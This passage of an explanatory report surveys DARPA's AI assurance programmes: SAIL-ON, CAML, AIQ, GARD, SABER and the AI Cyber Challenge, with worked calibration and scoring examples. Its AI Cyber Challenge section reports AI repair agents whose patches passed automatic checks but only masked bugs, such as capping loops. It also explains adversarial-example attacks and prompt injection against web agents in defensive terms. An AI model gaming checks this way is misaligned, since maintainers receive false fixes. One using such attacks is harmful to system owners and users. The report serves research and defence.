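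These measures deal well with the problem of researchers setting their own tests. They answer the objection itself less well, because a random generator still draws on a language that somebody wrote, and nothing ensures that its novelties occur as often as they would outside the laboratory. Holder and colleagues consider secrecy essential but accept that it makes results difficult for peer reviewers to verify. The military test was more relevant to DARPA's customer, but it was also a simulation. A more convincing check would be to rank agents by their SAIL-ON scores and see whether the ranking holds on real incidents that occurred after the agents were trained.

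### Statements of competence

CAML addressed a calmer situation, in which a person is deciding whether to give a machine a job. DARPA's *CAML* lists what existing systems could not communicate, including their strategy for a task, the gaps in their training for it, and their likelihood of success under specific conditions. When DARPA (2019) announced the programme, it explained that changes in weather or light could also affect a system's competence without its human partner knowing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* describes a plan for three years of research followed by a year of demonstrations.

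A competence statement is useful only if it names the conditions it covers. A drone might report that it finds the right vehicle on 90% of flights in clear weather and 50% in fog. Its operator can then wait for the fog to lift or send a person instead.

To judge such a statement, the operator needs to know whether the drone's forecasts are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Suppose the drone succeeds on nine of ten flights in clear weather and five of ten in fog. If it forecast a 90% chance of success for each clear flight and 50% for each foggy one, its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. A forecast of 70% for every flight would be too, because the drone succeeded on 14 of the 20, but it wouldn't help the operator decide when to keep the drone on the ground.

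The Brier score can separate the two. It is the average squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The constant forecast of 70% scores 0.21, the forecast that accounts for the weather scores 0.17, and an overconfident drone that always predicts 95% scores 0.27. The constant forecast is a useful baseline because a system that cannot beat it has learned nothing about its limits beyond its average success rate.

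A system can express great confidence and be wrong. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) distinguishes perceived from actual competence and compares the danger to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate it. CAML required performers to measure the accuracy of competence statements in four ways:

- Coverage is whether the system has identified everything that influences its competence.
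- Correctness is whether it knows the effect of each influence.
- Fidelity is whether it accurately predicts its level of competence.
- Reliability is whether it then maintains the level it stated.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022) reports one CAML team's results from the programme's second year. The team's software identified more than 95% of the conditions that controlled the learning system's competence, such as sunny weather. The team measured correctness by how often the software predicted the learning system's strategy, which is narrower than the general definition suggests. This score reached 100% when the software predicted a range of likely strategies and allowed for the system's natural variability. Fidelity was 80% when the software used a coarse summary of a few combinations of conditions and 99% when it used all the detail available.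 If a particular image classifier was more than 99% likely to fail, the software offered the operator or the learning system itself an alternative.

The fidelity figures are encouraging, but they compare two versions of the team's own method. A comparison with a constant forecast would be more informative, since a system that nearly always succeeds is easy to predict. The percentages also can't be raw Brier scores, which fall as forecasts improve. Coverage has a deeper limitation, because evaluators can calculate it only from a list of the conditions that matter. A drone that has never flown through volcanic ash may get a perfect coverage score if ash is also missing from the list. Its forecasts may be poorly calibrated in ash too, since they are based on past flights in other conditions. CAML's forecasts therefore need something like SAIL-ON's detectors to show when they no longer apply.

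### From forecasts to guarantees

DARPA (2024) announced AIQ after generative AI had made the problem familiar to the public. Patrick Shafto, the programme manager, had led a Rutgers University team in SAIL-ON's novelty working group. He objected to testing AI systems with quizzes designed like those for people. A chatbot may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it slightly, so a high score does not guarantee that its next answer will be correct.

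Statistics already offers a limited guarantee. If a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions drawn at random from a large pool, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the score is likely to be from the model's true success rate on the whole pool. At 95% confidence, the margin is

√[ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 1,000)] ≈ 0.043

or about 4.3 percentage points. The result makes no assumption about how the model works, which is a great strength. However, it covers only questions from the same pool. If users phrase their questions differently, they are drawing from another pool, and the margin no longer applies. More quiz questions would narrow the margin without removing this restriction.

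AIQ's researchers hope to do better by combining measurement with a theory of the models. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* hypothesises that mathematics can guarantee what a system is capable of, when the capability will or won't appear, and why. According to GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a summary of the call on a grant-listing site, the programme starts with guarantees for specific problems and extends them to classes of problems, including "natural" classes. In TA1, mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists develop the guarantees. TA2 brings in computational, cognitive and behavioural scientists to test them at scale, as NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is working with DARPA on the programme.

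Proposals were due in August 2024. In December 2025, the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to lead test and evaluation and develop a new framework for it, called MAGNET (*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). AIQ's evaluation tools were therefore still in development at the start of 2026. A guarantee for a well-defined class of problems seems achievable, as the example from statistics suggests. A guarantee for whatever users may ask would have to cover situations that nobody has described, and SAIL-ON's experience gives little reason to expect one soon.

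### Language models and the choice to abstain

How often a language model outputs "I don't know" depends partly on how people score its answers. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a developer who trains a model to do well on such tests also trains it to guess.

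A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, an error loses three points, and the 20% guess would lose 2.2 points on average. To choose well, the model still needs a calibrated estimate of its chances, which was the problem CAML addressed. The probabilities that a language model assigns to its next words are a poor substitute because they also depend on wording. A model may divide its probability among several ways of expressing the same fact and appear unsure of all of them.

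Current models also carry out long tasks as agents, where the decision to stop can matter more than any single answer. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* argues that tests should move into real settings, because models have begun to reach the top scores on most major benchmarks. Its examples include building and releasing a product, running a complete scientific experiment and dealing with a government bureaucracy. Such tests partly answer the objection to SAIL-ON, since evaluators need not invent the difficulties an agent meets. But they also give evaluators less control. When nobody has planted a change at a known moment, evaluators can see that an agent carried on too long, but they may not be able to tell when it should have stopped.

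## What did DARPA's GARD programme achieve against deliberate deception?

DARPA set up Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to defend machine learning against attackers who search for the input that will do the most damage. Such attackers tailor their inputs to a system's weaknesses, which the evaluators in SAIL-ON did not do. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person would have read it correctly. Hava Siegelmann, the first programme manager, wanted machine learning to be "safe and incapable of being deceived". Bruce Draper, who later ran the programme, told the Open Source Initiative that criminals had already worked out how to fool one company's AI malware detector and then attacked the company's customers.

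DARPA's 2019 call covered attacks by people who knew everything about a model, people who could only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and people who had no access and had to practise on a substitute. It also covered stickers on physical objects and corrupted training data, which can plant the backdoors that IARPA's TrojAI looked for. Siegelmann's model for a general defence was the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one.

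The TA1 teams worked on theory and defences, the TA2 team built the testbed, and a separate government evaluator designed the scenarios and ran the tests. DARPA regarded all of this as basic research and excluded military systems and data.

### How tiny changes add up

A model that does nothing but add up its inputs is enough to show the weakness. Suppose a classifier looks at a picture of 100 × 100 pixels, each with a brightness *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and calculates a score:

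*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*

The classifier reports a stop sign if the score is above zero. Half of the weights *w*ᵢ are +0.02 and half are −0.02, and a particular photograph scores 1.5. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so the 10,000 changes together lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. A person would probably see no difference, since no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range.

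Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. DARPA excluded research on ordinary noise from GARD because an attacker can reliably produce an input that would almost never occur by chance. A neural network is more complicated than a sum, but it often responds to small changes enough like one to have the same weakness.

### Training on attacked examples

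The most promising defence in 2019 was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it. For each training picture, software looks for the small change that most increases the model's error, usually by taking several steps in the direction that makes the error grow. It then adjusts the model's settings so that the model gives the right answer for the altered picture, and repeats the process with the next pictures. In symbols, developers choose the settings *θ* that achieve

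min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

where *L* measures the error and *δ* must stay within the limit *ε*. The inner maximum represents the attacker, and the outer minimum represents the developer.

The method is slow because every training step includes a small attack. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) applied it to software that locates objects in photographs. One pass through a standard image collection took about 32 hours on ten graphics processors, and they stopped after ten passes because of the computation required. The method also often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the tests in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023), every defence was less accurate than ordinary training on two common image collections when there was no attack.

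The protection also works only against the kind of change used in training, which was DARPA's main objection. In the stop-sign example, a developer might train the classifier to withstand changes of 0.01 to every pixel. A sticker over 100 pixels, 1% of the picture, could still change each of those pixels completely and move the score by up to 100 × 0.02 = 2.

### The tools GARD built

GARD's most visible products help people test defences. DARPA (2021) announced their public release and credited them to Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. The main one is Armory, a testbed that runs a model through a defined scenario, with and without an attack, so that other researchers can repeat the result. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that began outside GARD for academics to share their work.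 GARD's teams added datasets and evaluation methods to make ART a standard tool for developers.

MITRE supplied datasets of physical attacks. The first, APRICOT, contains photographs of adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to make software detect the wrong object. These patches were designed and printed beforehand, so evaluators cannot adapt them to a new defence. Dynamic APRICOT instead contains more than 1,000 photographs of green screens, taken at different distances, heights and angles. Evaluators can digitally insert a new patch and match it to the lighting of the original scene.

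Google contributed a self-study course built around "test dummies", deliberately flawed defences based on common ideas. Researchers practise finding the flaws. Draper wanted them to learn to avoid the same mistakes in their own work, and compared the whole effort to cryptography, which had improved because outsiders could attack its methods.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

Cryptographers assume that an enemy knows how a system works, an idea called Kerckhoffs's principle. *Ares* (2022) says research on adversarial examples has largely followed this principle, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence. The alternative is to attack the undefended model and then check whether the defence stops the same inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) calls such tests "of very limited utility", because a real attacker would change tactics.

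An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence it targets. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen published defences. For each one, the researchers read the paper for possible weaknesses, studied the code, built an attack aimed at what they had found, and revised it when it fell short. The original evaluations had missed these weaknesses, and some of the defences failed in similar ways.

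It is pessimistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge, and *Ares* acknowledges that the assumption does not persuade many practitioners. A criminal may well not have a company's model. But a defender rarely knows what an attacker has learned, and a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less. Some models are also free to download, so anyone can study them.

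Armory's *Scenarios* includes results for simple baseline defences, which compress an image or video to try to destroy the attacker's changes. These defences are points of comparison, not the best work of GARD's teams. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer.

| Task and attack | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify overhead scenes; faint change to the whole picture | 93% | 6% | 40% |
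| Classify overhead scenes; visible patch | 93% | 23% | 21% |
| Recognise actions in video; faint changes, weakest setting | 92% | 0% | 81% |
| Recognise actions in video; faint changes, strongest setting | 92% | 0% | 23% |
| Recognise actions in video; altered border, 10% of the frame | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| Identify local climate zones; patch on one of two sensors, 5% of the image | 58% | 0% | 0% |

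Compression helped a good deal against faint changes but hardly at all against patches and borders, and DARPA had complained about this kind of narrowness. In the climate test, the model combined radar with optical images, but altering either one alone reduced its accuracy to zero. A second sensor therefore gives little protection unless the model has learned to check one against the other.

The 40% in the first row flatters the defence, because the attack had been prepared against the model without compression. GARD's main score had the same weakness. It measured the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovered:

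Defence figure of merit = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

*N* is the accuracy without an attack, *P* the accuracy under attack with no defence, and *M* the accuracy under attack with the defence. For the first row this gives (40 − 6) / (93 − 6) = 0.39. DARPA's targets were 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third, so ordinary image compression would have met the first target if the attacker did not know it was being used. The final target would have required about 89% accuracy under the same attack.

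DARPA also compared each defence with an existing one. In sound and video, it wanted the final defences to recover 100 times as much lost accuracy as the existing defence, which is possible only if the existing defence recovers 1% of the loss or less. DARPA published these goals before anyone had built the testbed, and they look more like ambitions than forecasts.

Object detectors, which both locate and name things, also did badly. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* uses simulated street and overhead views. In one overhead test, a patch reduced an undefended detector's mean average precision, a standard score with a maximum of 1, from 0.65 to 0.05. The detector also reported about 56 non-existent objects per image, up from three before the attack. A detector that also used depth data fell from 0.66 to 0.14. Each test used only 20 images, but the effects are too large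 to be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues had much better results with a defence designed for patches. Their software finds the patch, blanks it out and passes the rest of the picture to the detector. On ordinary photographs the detector scored 49.0%, with or without the defence. Under attack it scored 14.4% without the defence and 45.0% with it. They also attacked the whole system, including the software that looks for patches, and report that their defence still did better than the alternatives.

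Tests on the two APRICOT datasets suggest that attackers gain a lot by adapting. In Liu and colleagues' test on the original photographs, the printed patches fooled an undefended detector about 8% of the time, and their defence reduced this to about 2%. In an Armory test on the green-screen version, new patches fooled an undefended detector 99% of the time. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but a low success rate for old patches is weak evidence of safety.

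### Is "guaranteeing" the right word?

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer. Changing each pixel by up to *ε* can move the stop-sign classifier's score by at most *ε* × Σ|*w*ᵢ| = 200*ε*. The photograph scores 1.5, so no attack can flip the answer if it changes each pixel by less than 1.5 / 200 = 0.0075. This guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it applies only to one photograph and one way of measuring change, and it does not cover the sticker. The calculation is much harder for a neural network, so researchers usually settle for a cautious estimate of the safe limit.

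Liu and colleagues have a proof of this kind for part of their defence. It shows that if the software's first estimate of a patch's outline is close enough to the truth, a later step will cover the whole patch. It doesn't show that the first estimate will be close enough during an attack, or that the detector will work correctly on the rest of the picture.

Most defences are backed only by having survived the attacks people have tried, not by proof. GARD's rules made it hard to go beyond this kind of evidence, because DARPA barred the teams from developing new attacks and relied on published ones, which the TA2 team adapted to each scenario. This probably limited the risk of a defence programme producing new ways to attack AI, but it also meant that a good score in GARD showed only that a defence had withstood known methods, not whether it would withstand what a determined attacker might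 invent.

By that standard, GARD did not guarantee robustness against deception, despite its name. DARPA's *GARD* lists the testbed, the toolbox, a dataset and the training material as the programme's products, and the independent report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) describes the outcome in much the same way. DARPA's summary includes no score against the 0.95 target. The programme's more lasting achievement was to make weak defences easier to expose, which matters because researchers in the field had often overestimated their own work.

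### The handover and the upkeep of the tools

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that ran GARD, announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon had created CDAO in 2022 to speed up its adoption of AI. Turek expected CDAO to adapt the tools for military use. He also said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise and physical attacks. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

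There is little public evidence of what happened next. The website of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, directs readers to Armory and ART, but as with DARPA's explanation tools, this is not evidence that anyone uses them. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, reproduces a notice that reserves the original Armory for GARD's teams and directs everyone else to a successor, armory-library, which it describes as under active development. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, the original last changed on 19 January 2024, so that description dates from then or earlier.

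Google's course was still useful to researchers a year later. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI systems can break published defences without human help, cites it. This kind of automation would make adaptive testing easier for defenders, but it would also make it easier for anyone else to carry out adaptive attacks.

### From open tools to battlefield tests

DARPA's successor programme, SABER, tests the military systems that GARD excluded. DARPA explained in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most attacks had been demonstrated in laboratories, where researchers control the data and have access to the model. Nobody knew how well they would work on a moving vehicle in bad light. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, wants to build an exemplary "red team", a group that plays the enemy. It will combine physical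 objects, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. He argued in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data feeds and communication links around it.

The 24-month plan has two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out how DARPA will score the red team:

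*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h averages 10 km/h under attack, *P* is 0.5. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights *θ* add up to one. The goal is to raise *R* by 40% between the first and last tests of each exercise, which means reducing the sum in the brackets by about 29%. Depending on the weights, a cheap attack that slows the vehicle could score higher than an expensive one that stops it, which is reasonable because an enemy's budget is also limited.

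None of this requires the vehicle to become harder to fool. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme assesses vulnerability but "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the teams supplying the vehicles. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. Secrecy makes sense for working attacks on military equipment, but it means outside researchers will not be able to check the results or build on most of them, which was the advantage Draper saw in openness.

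In February 2026, DARPA awarded contracts worth $3.9 million to BAE Systems, as reported in Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The plan allows four months of preparation, so if that period began with the February contracts, the first exercise would have begun around the middle of 2026.

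RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, warns that attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability and that governance proposals rarely address such attacks.

### Robustness in 2026

Adversarial training is still used for image models, but it offers only partial protection. In *ARMOR++* (2026), researchers used it to strengthen a detector of AI-generated images, which kept 94.6% accuracy on ordinary inputs. The strongest conventional attack they tried succeeded against the strengthened detector about 6% of the time. Their new method, in which AI agents choose and combine techniques, succeeded about 20% of the time, so an evaluator using only the conventional attack would have thought the detector much safer than it was. The researchers had not tailored the new method to the defence, and they caution that broader conclusions require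 a fully adaptive test.

SABER excludes language models, and much of GARD's mathematics is hard to apply to them. In a photograph, *ε* can limit how much each pixel changes. Text has no equally natural limit, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Language models acting as agents also read web pages and files written by strangers, who may attack the model by hiding instructions in them, which is known as prompt injection.

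*WARD* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training for this problem. A separate "guard" model inspects what a web agent reads, and an attacking model writes hidden instructions to get past it. Software discards instructions that are implausible or no longer serve the attacker's purpose, and the guard then trains on the ones that got past it. This improves on training with a fixed list because the guard can adapt as the attacker changes its methods. But the guard learns only from tricks the attacking model can find, and a person may think of others.

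## What did the AI Cyber Challenge buy?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. It ran from August 2023 to August 2025. Using AI to secure other software is not AI assurance, but the organisers faced the related problem of telling whether a repair written by a language model is correct.

The competition concentrated on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Banks, utilities and hospitals depend on it, and some projects have a single volunteer maintainer. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a younger American agency, joined in March 2024. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, it committed $20 million to prizes and to helping teams put their technology to use.

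### Entrants, prizes and conditions

Forty-two teams entered through either an open track or a small-business track that also required a technical paper. Trail of Bits, a New York security company in the small-business track, received $1 million from DARPA, so it could pay engineers before it had won anything.

In the semifinal of August 2024, the organisers planted 59 flaws in modified copies of five widely used programs, including the Linux kernel. DARPA (2024) reported that the teams' systems found 22 of these flaws and patched 15. They also found a real bug in SQLite, a database engine used in billions of devices. The top seven teams each received $2 million and a year to improve their systems. After three unscored practice rounds, the final offered prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

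These semifinal and final prizes add up to $22.5 million, and DARPA put the total at $29.5 million. Seven small-business awards of $1 million each would account for the difference.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for using their models during development, according to DARPA (2025). To accept a prize, a team had to agree to release its system as open source after the final. Four teams released theirs on the day DARPA announced the winners.

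### From a flaw to a tested patch

Suppose a programmer adds code to a library that reads image files. Each file contains a caption and its length, and the new code copies the caption into a space for 64 characters without checking that it fits. A file with a 200-character caption will overwrite neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

In the final, a change like this triggered a message to every team's system, which then had six hours to respond. (It had twelve when the task was to search a whole program.) Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how the finalists' systems worked. Most would have handled the caption flaw roughly as follows:

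1. The system compiles the library and starts fuzzing it, which means feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones cause a crash. The inputs go in through a harness, a small program that passes them to the code under test.
2. A language model reads the new code and marks the unchecked copy as suspicious. It then writes a short Python program that generates image files with long captions. Files that fail to cause a crash can still give the fuzzer useful starting points.
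3. One file crashes the library, and a monitoring tool reports where the memory error occurred. The file is now a proof of vulnerability, because anyone can run it and see the crash. The system checks that it has not already reported the same flaw, then submits the file.
4. A language model works out the cause and writes a patch that rejects captions longer than 64 characters.
5. The system rebuilds the library and runs the proof again. Most systems also run the project's own tests, since a patch that disabled captions altogether would stop the crash too. If any check fails, the model tries again.
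6. The system submits the patch and links it to the proof in a "bundle", so that a developer can see that they concern the same flaw.

The organisers then tested the patch against their own proofs of that flaw and every team's, so a repair that blocked only one file would fail.

These tests are useful but fall well short of formal verification. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple AI repair agents the proofs for the final's planted flaws and had people review the patches that passed every automatic check. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches limited the repetitions of an endless loop instead of correcting the mistake that caused it. The competition did not assess this kind of correctness, so a maintainer might reject some of the patches that earned points.

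### How the scoring rewarded useful work

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, because a patch saves a developer more work. Systems could also earn a point by judging whether a warning from another code-checking tool was genuine. The value of all these submissions fell with time:

points = full value × [0.5 + time remaining / (2 × time allowed)]

A proof submitted halfway through would earn 1.5 points, and a patch 4.5. Linking them correctly would add half their sum, or 3 points, for a total of 9. The same linked pair would earn 12 if submitted immediately. An incorrect link turned the bonus into a penalty.

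The organisers then multiplied a team's score on each challenge by a factor that depended on *r*, the share of its submissions that were accurate:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

The penalty for being wrong was mild, but it decided second place. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%.

### The results and their two sets of percentages

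The teams found 54 planted flaws in the final and patched 43 of them. By DARPA's count, they also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for real flaws.

Andrew Carney, the programme manager, presented the results in Las Vegas in August 2025. His *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gave success rates of 77% for finding planted flaws and 61% for patching them, or 54 and 43 out of 70. Axios reported the same figures. The current version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86% and 68%, using the same counts but a total of 63. According to an editor's note, the competition's administrator reviewed the total and determined that only 63 flaws had been planted.

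The note does not explain what happened to the other seven. Zhang and colleagues also count 63 flaws, in 48 challenges. They exclude five other challenges that were not scored because they had no harness. The seven flaws may have been in those five, but DARPA has not confirmed this.

DARPA's page also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified. It is the share of all planted flaws. The teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found (43 of 54).

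The discovery rate rose sharply from 37% in the semifinal, but the final used different flaws and more programs, and the teams had fewer restrictions on their computing. The models had also improved between the two rounds.

### What separated the winners

The finalists differed widely in how much they relied on AI. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison based on interviews before the results, describes Fuzzing Brain as producing about 90% of its proofs by direct AI reasoning. Lacrosse relied on hundreds of conventional fuzzing agents. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, combined the two approaches and won. Its leader, Taesoo Kim, argued in The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) that giving up on traditional tools was "not the way to go".

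Reliability seems to have mattered more than any of these choices. The final lasted about 143 hours over seven phases, and nobody could restart a system that failed. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures, and patch accuracy excludes duplicates.

| Team | Score | Patch accuracy | Spending in the final | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 84% | $103,000 | Did not work on one group of Java challenges |
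| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79% | $40,000 | Stopped after the third phase |
| Theori | 210.7 | 32% | $32,000 | Stopped after the fourth phase; many wrong patches |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23% | $75,000 | Many wrong patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% | $58,000 | Configuration fault; missed some easy flaws |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 75% | $40,000 | Software bug affected patch submission |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 33% | $8,000 | Ran out of computing resources and crashed |

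Theori scored more than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it had chosen to submit some patches without a proof, and it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. It finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million less.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the planted flaws were to find and patch. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63, and Claude Code, a general coding agent running a model from early 2025, correctly patched 33 when given the proofs. They conclude that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. But these tests ran under ideal conditions. The fuzzer was pointed at the right harness, for example, and nothing had to run unattended for six days.

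The language models helped the finalists find more flaws. The finalists proved 22 that fuzzing alone could not find, many of them in Java programs whose inputs had to follow complicated rules. Fuzzing Brain added only language models to basic fuzzing and still found several of these, so the models were probably the main reason the finalists found them.

Zhang and colleagues presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. It is the best available account because they had the source code and the full competition database, but some of them were involved in the competition, including Kim and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise it.

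### What the $152 covers

DARPA advertised an average cost of about $152 "per competition task". Carney's presentation defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct judgement of a warning or a bundle, so a single flaw could account for several successes. DARPA's comparison of the figure with bug bounties is therefore misleading. Bug bounties are the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws, and they can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

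The seven teams spent $359,000 in the scored final, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on cloud computing. Dividing the total by DARPA's average of $152 per success gives about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only about 590 submissions, correct or not, after removing duplicates, so DARPA's average appears to include duplicates. Lacrosse's system alone generated more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw before it crashed.

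Cost per distinct flaw is a more useful measure. By DARPA's count, the teams found 72 planted and real flaws, at about $5,000 each. A single user would pay less, because seven systems were searching for the same flaws. Trail of Bits (2025) reports 28 flaws found and 19 patches for $39,600, or about $1,400 per flaw and $2,100 per patch. This is still cheap compared with employing specialists, but it is well above the "tens to hundreds of dollars" that Carney mentioned on an Open Source Security Foundation podcast.

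These figures exclude the prizes, which were about 82 times what the teams spent in the final. They also exclude engineers' salaries, the model credits used in development and the organisers' work in planting the flaws. Divided among the 72 flaws, the prize money alone comes to about $410,000 each. But DARPA was paying for reusable systems, so the value of the prizes depends on what happened after the final.

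### What maintainers did with the reports

Seven organisations could easily have flooded maintainers with dubious bug reports, so the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) arranged for a security company, Ada Logics, to check the real flaws from the final before anyone reported them. Woeste describes the process for OSTIF in *Hack to the Future*. Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, whereas DARPA had announced 18 and Zhang and colleagues count 25.

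Some of the 27 mattered little to the maintainers. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect errors when it processes a file, so they do not treat such errors as security flaws. Other projects had already fixed their bugs. Woeste suggests this was partly because teams had given them new harnesses, which exposed the same bugs before the checking was complete. She concludes that a system should read a project's security policy before it reports anything.

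DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important software outside the competition, with up to $200,000 for each team. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and received $830,000. This works out at $10,000 per flaw. The $10,000 limit per project that Cybersecurity Dive reports may have applied to each team separately, because a single limit for each of 30-odd projects would have kept the total to little more than $300,000.

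There is no public count of how many of those 83 flaws maintainers have fixed. Carney says some teams documented patches nearly identical to the ones maintainers adopted. The teams' own later totals give a rough idea of how maintainers responded. FuzzingBrain reports 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of those flaws and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and when Woeste wrote, maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more.

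Companies that run critical infrastructure were slower to respond. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some companies did not understand how the system would work for them and others could not get permission to use it. The biggest success Cybersecurity Dive found was Trail of Bits' project with the Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for this, because the software in such devices usually comes without readable source code.

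### What a prize competition does well and badly

Because it ran a competition, DARPA did not have to choose the best method in advance. It could pay conventional security researchers and AI enthusiasts to attempt the same task, then compare them on a public scoreboard. XAI had ended without such a comparison. The open-source condition also gave other people the right to use the results, even if a team lost interest.

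Only $8.5 million of the $29.5 million depended on the final, so the competition was less of a gamble for the finalists than if all the money had been awarded at the end. The earlier payments worked much like research funding awarded in stages, which probably helped universities and small companies stay in the competition.

However, a single scored run is a poor way to compare research ideas. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proofs but came sixth because of the fault in its patch submission. A research contract would have allowed time to fix it and repeat the test. The organisers had also designed their data collection for scoring and live monitoring, so even Zhang and colleagues often could not tell why a system had missed a particular flaw.

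The teams designed their systems to score well under the competition's rules. Commercial models were a safer choice than open ones, and only one team used a model it had adapted itself. Many of the released systems depended on the competition's infrastructure, so they were difficult to run elsewhere. Team Atlanta's researchers have since developed OSS-CRS, a framework for running and combining such systems. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts it, so the work has somewhere to continue after DARPA's involvement.

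### Would it have happened anyway?

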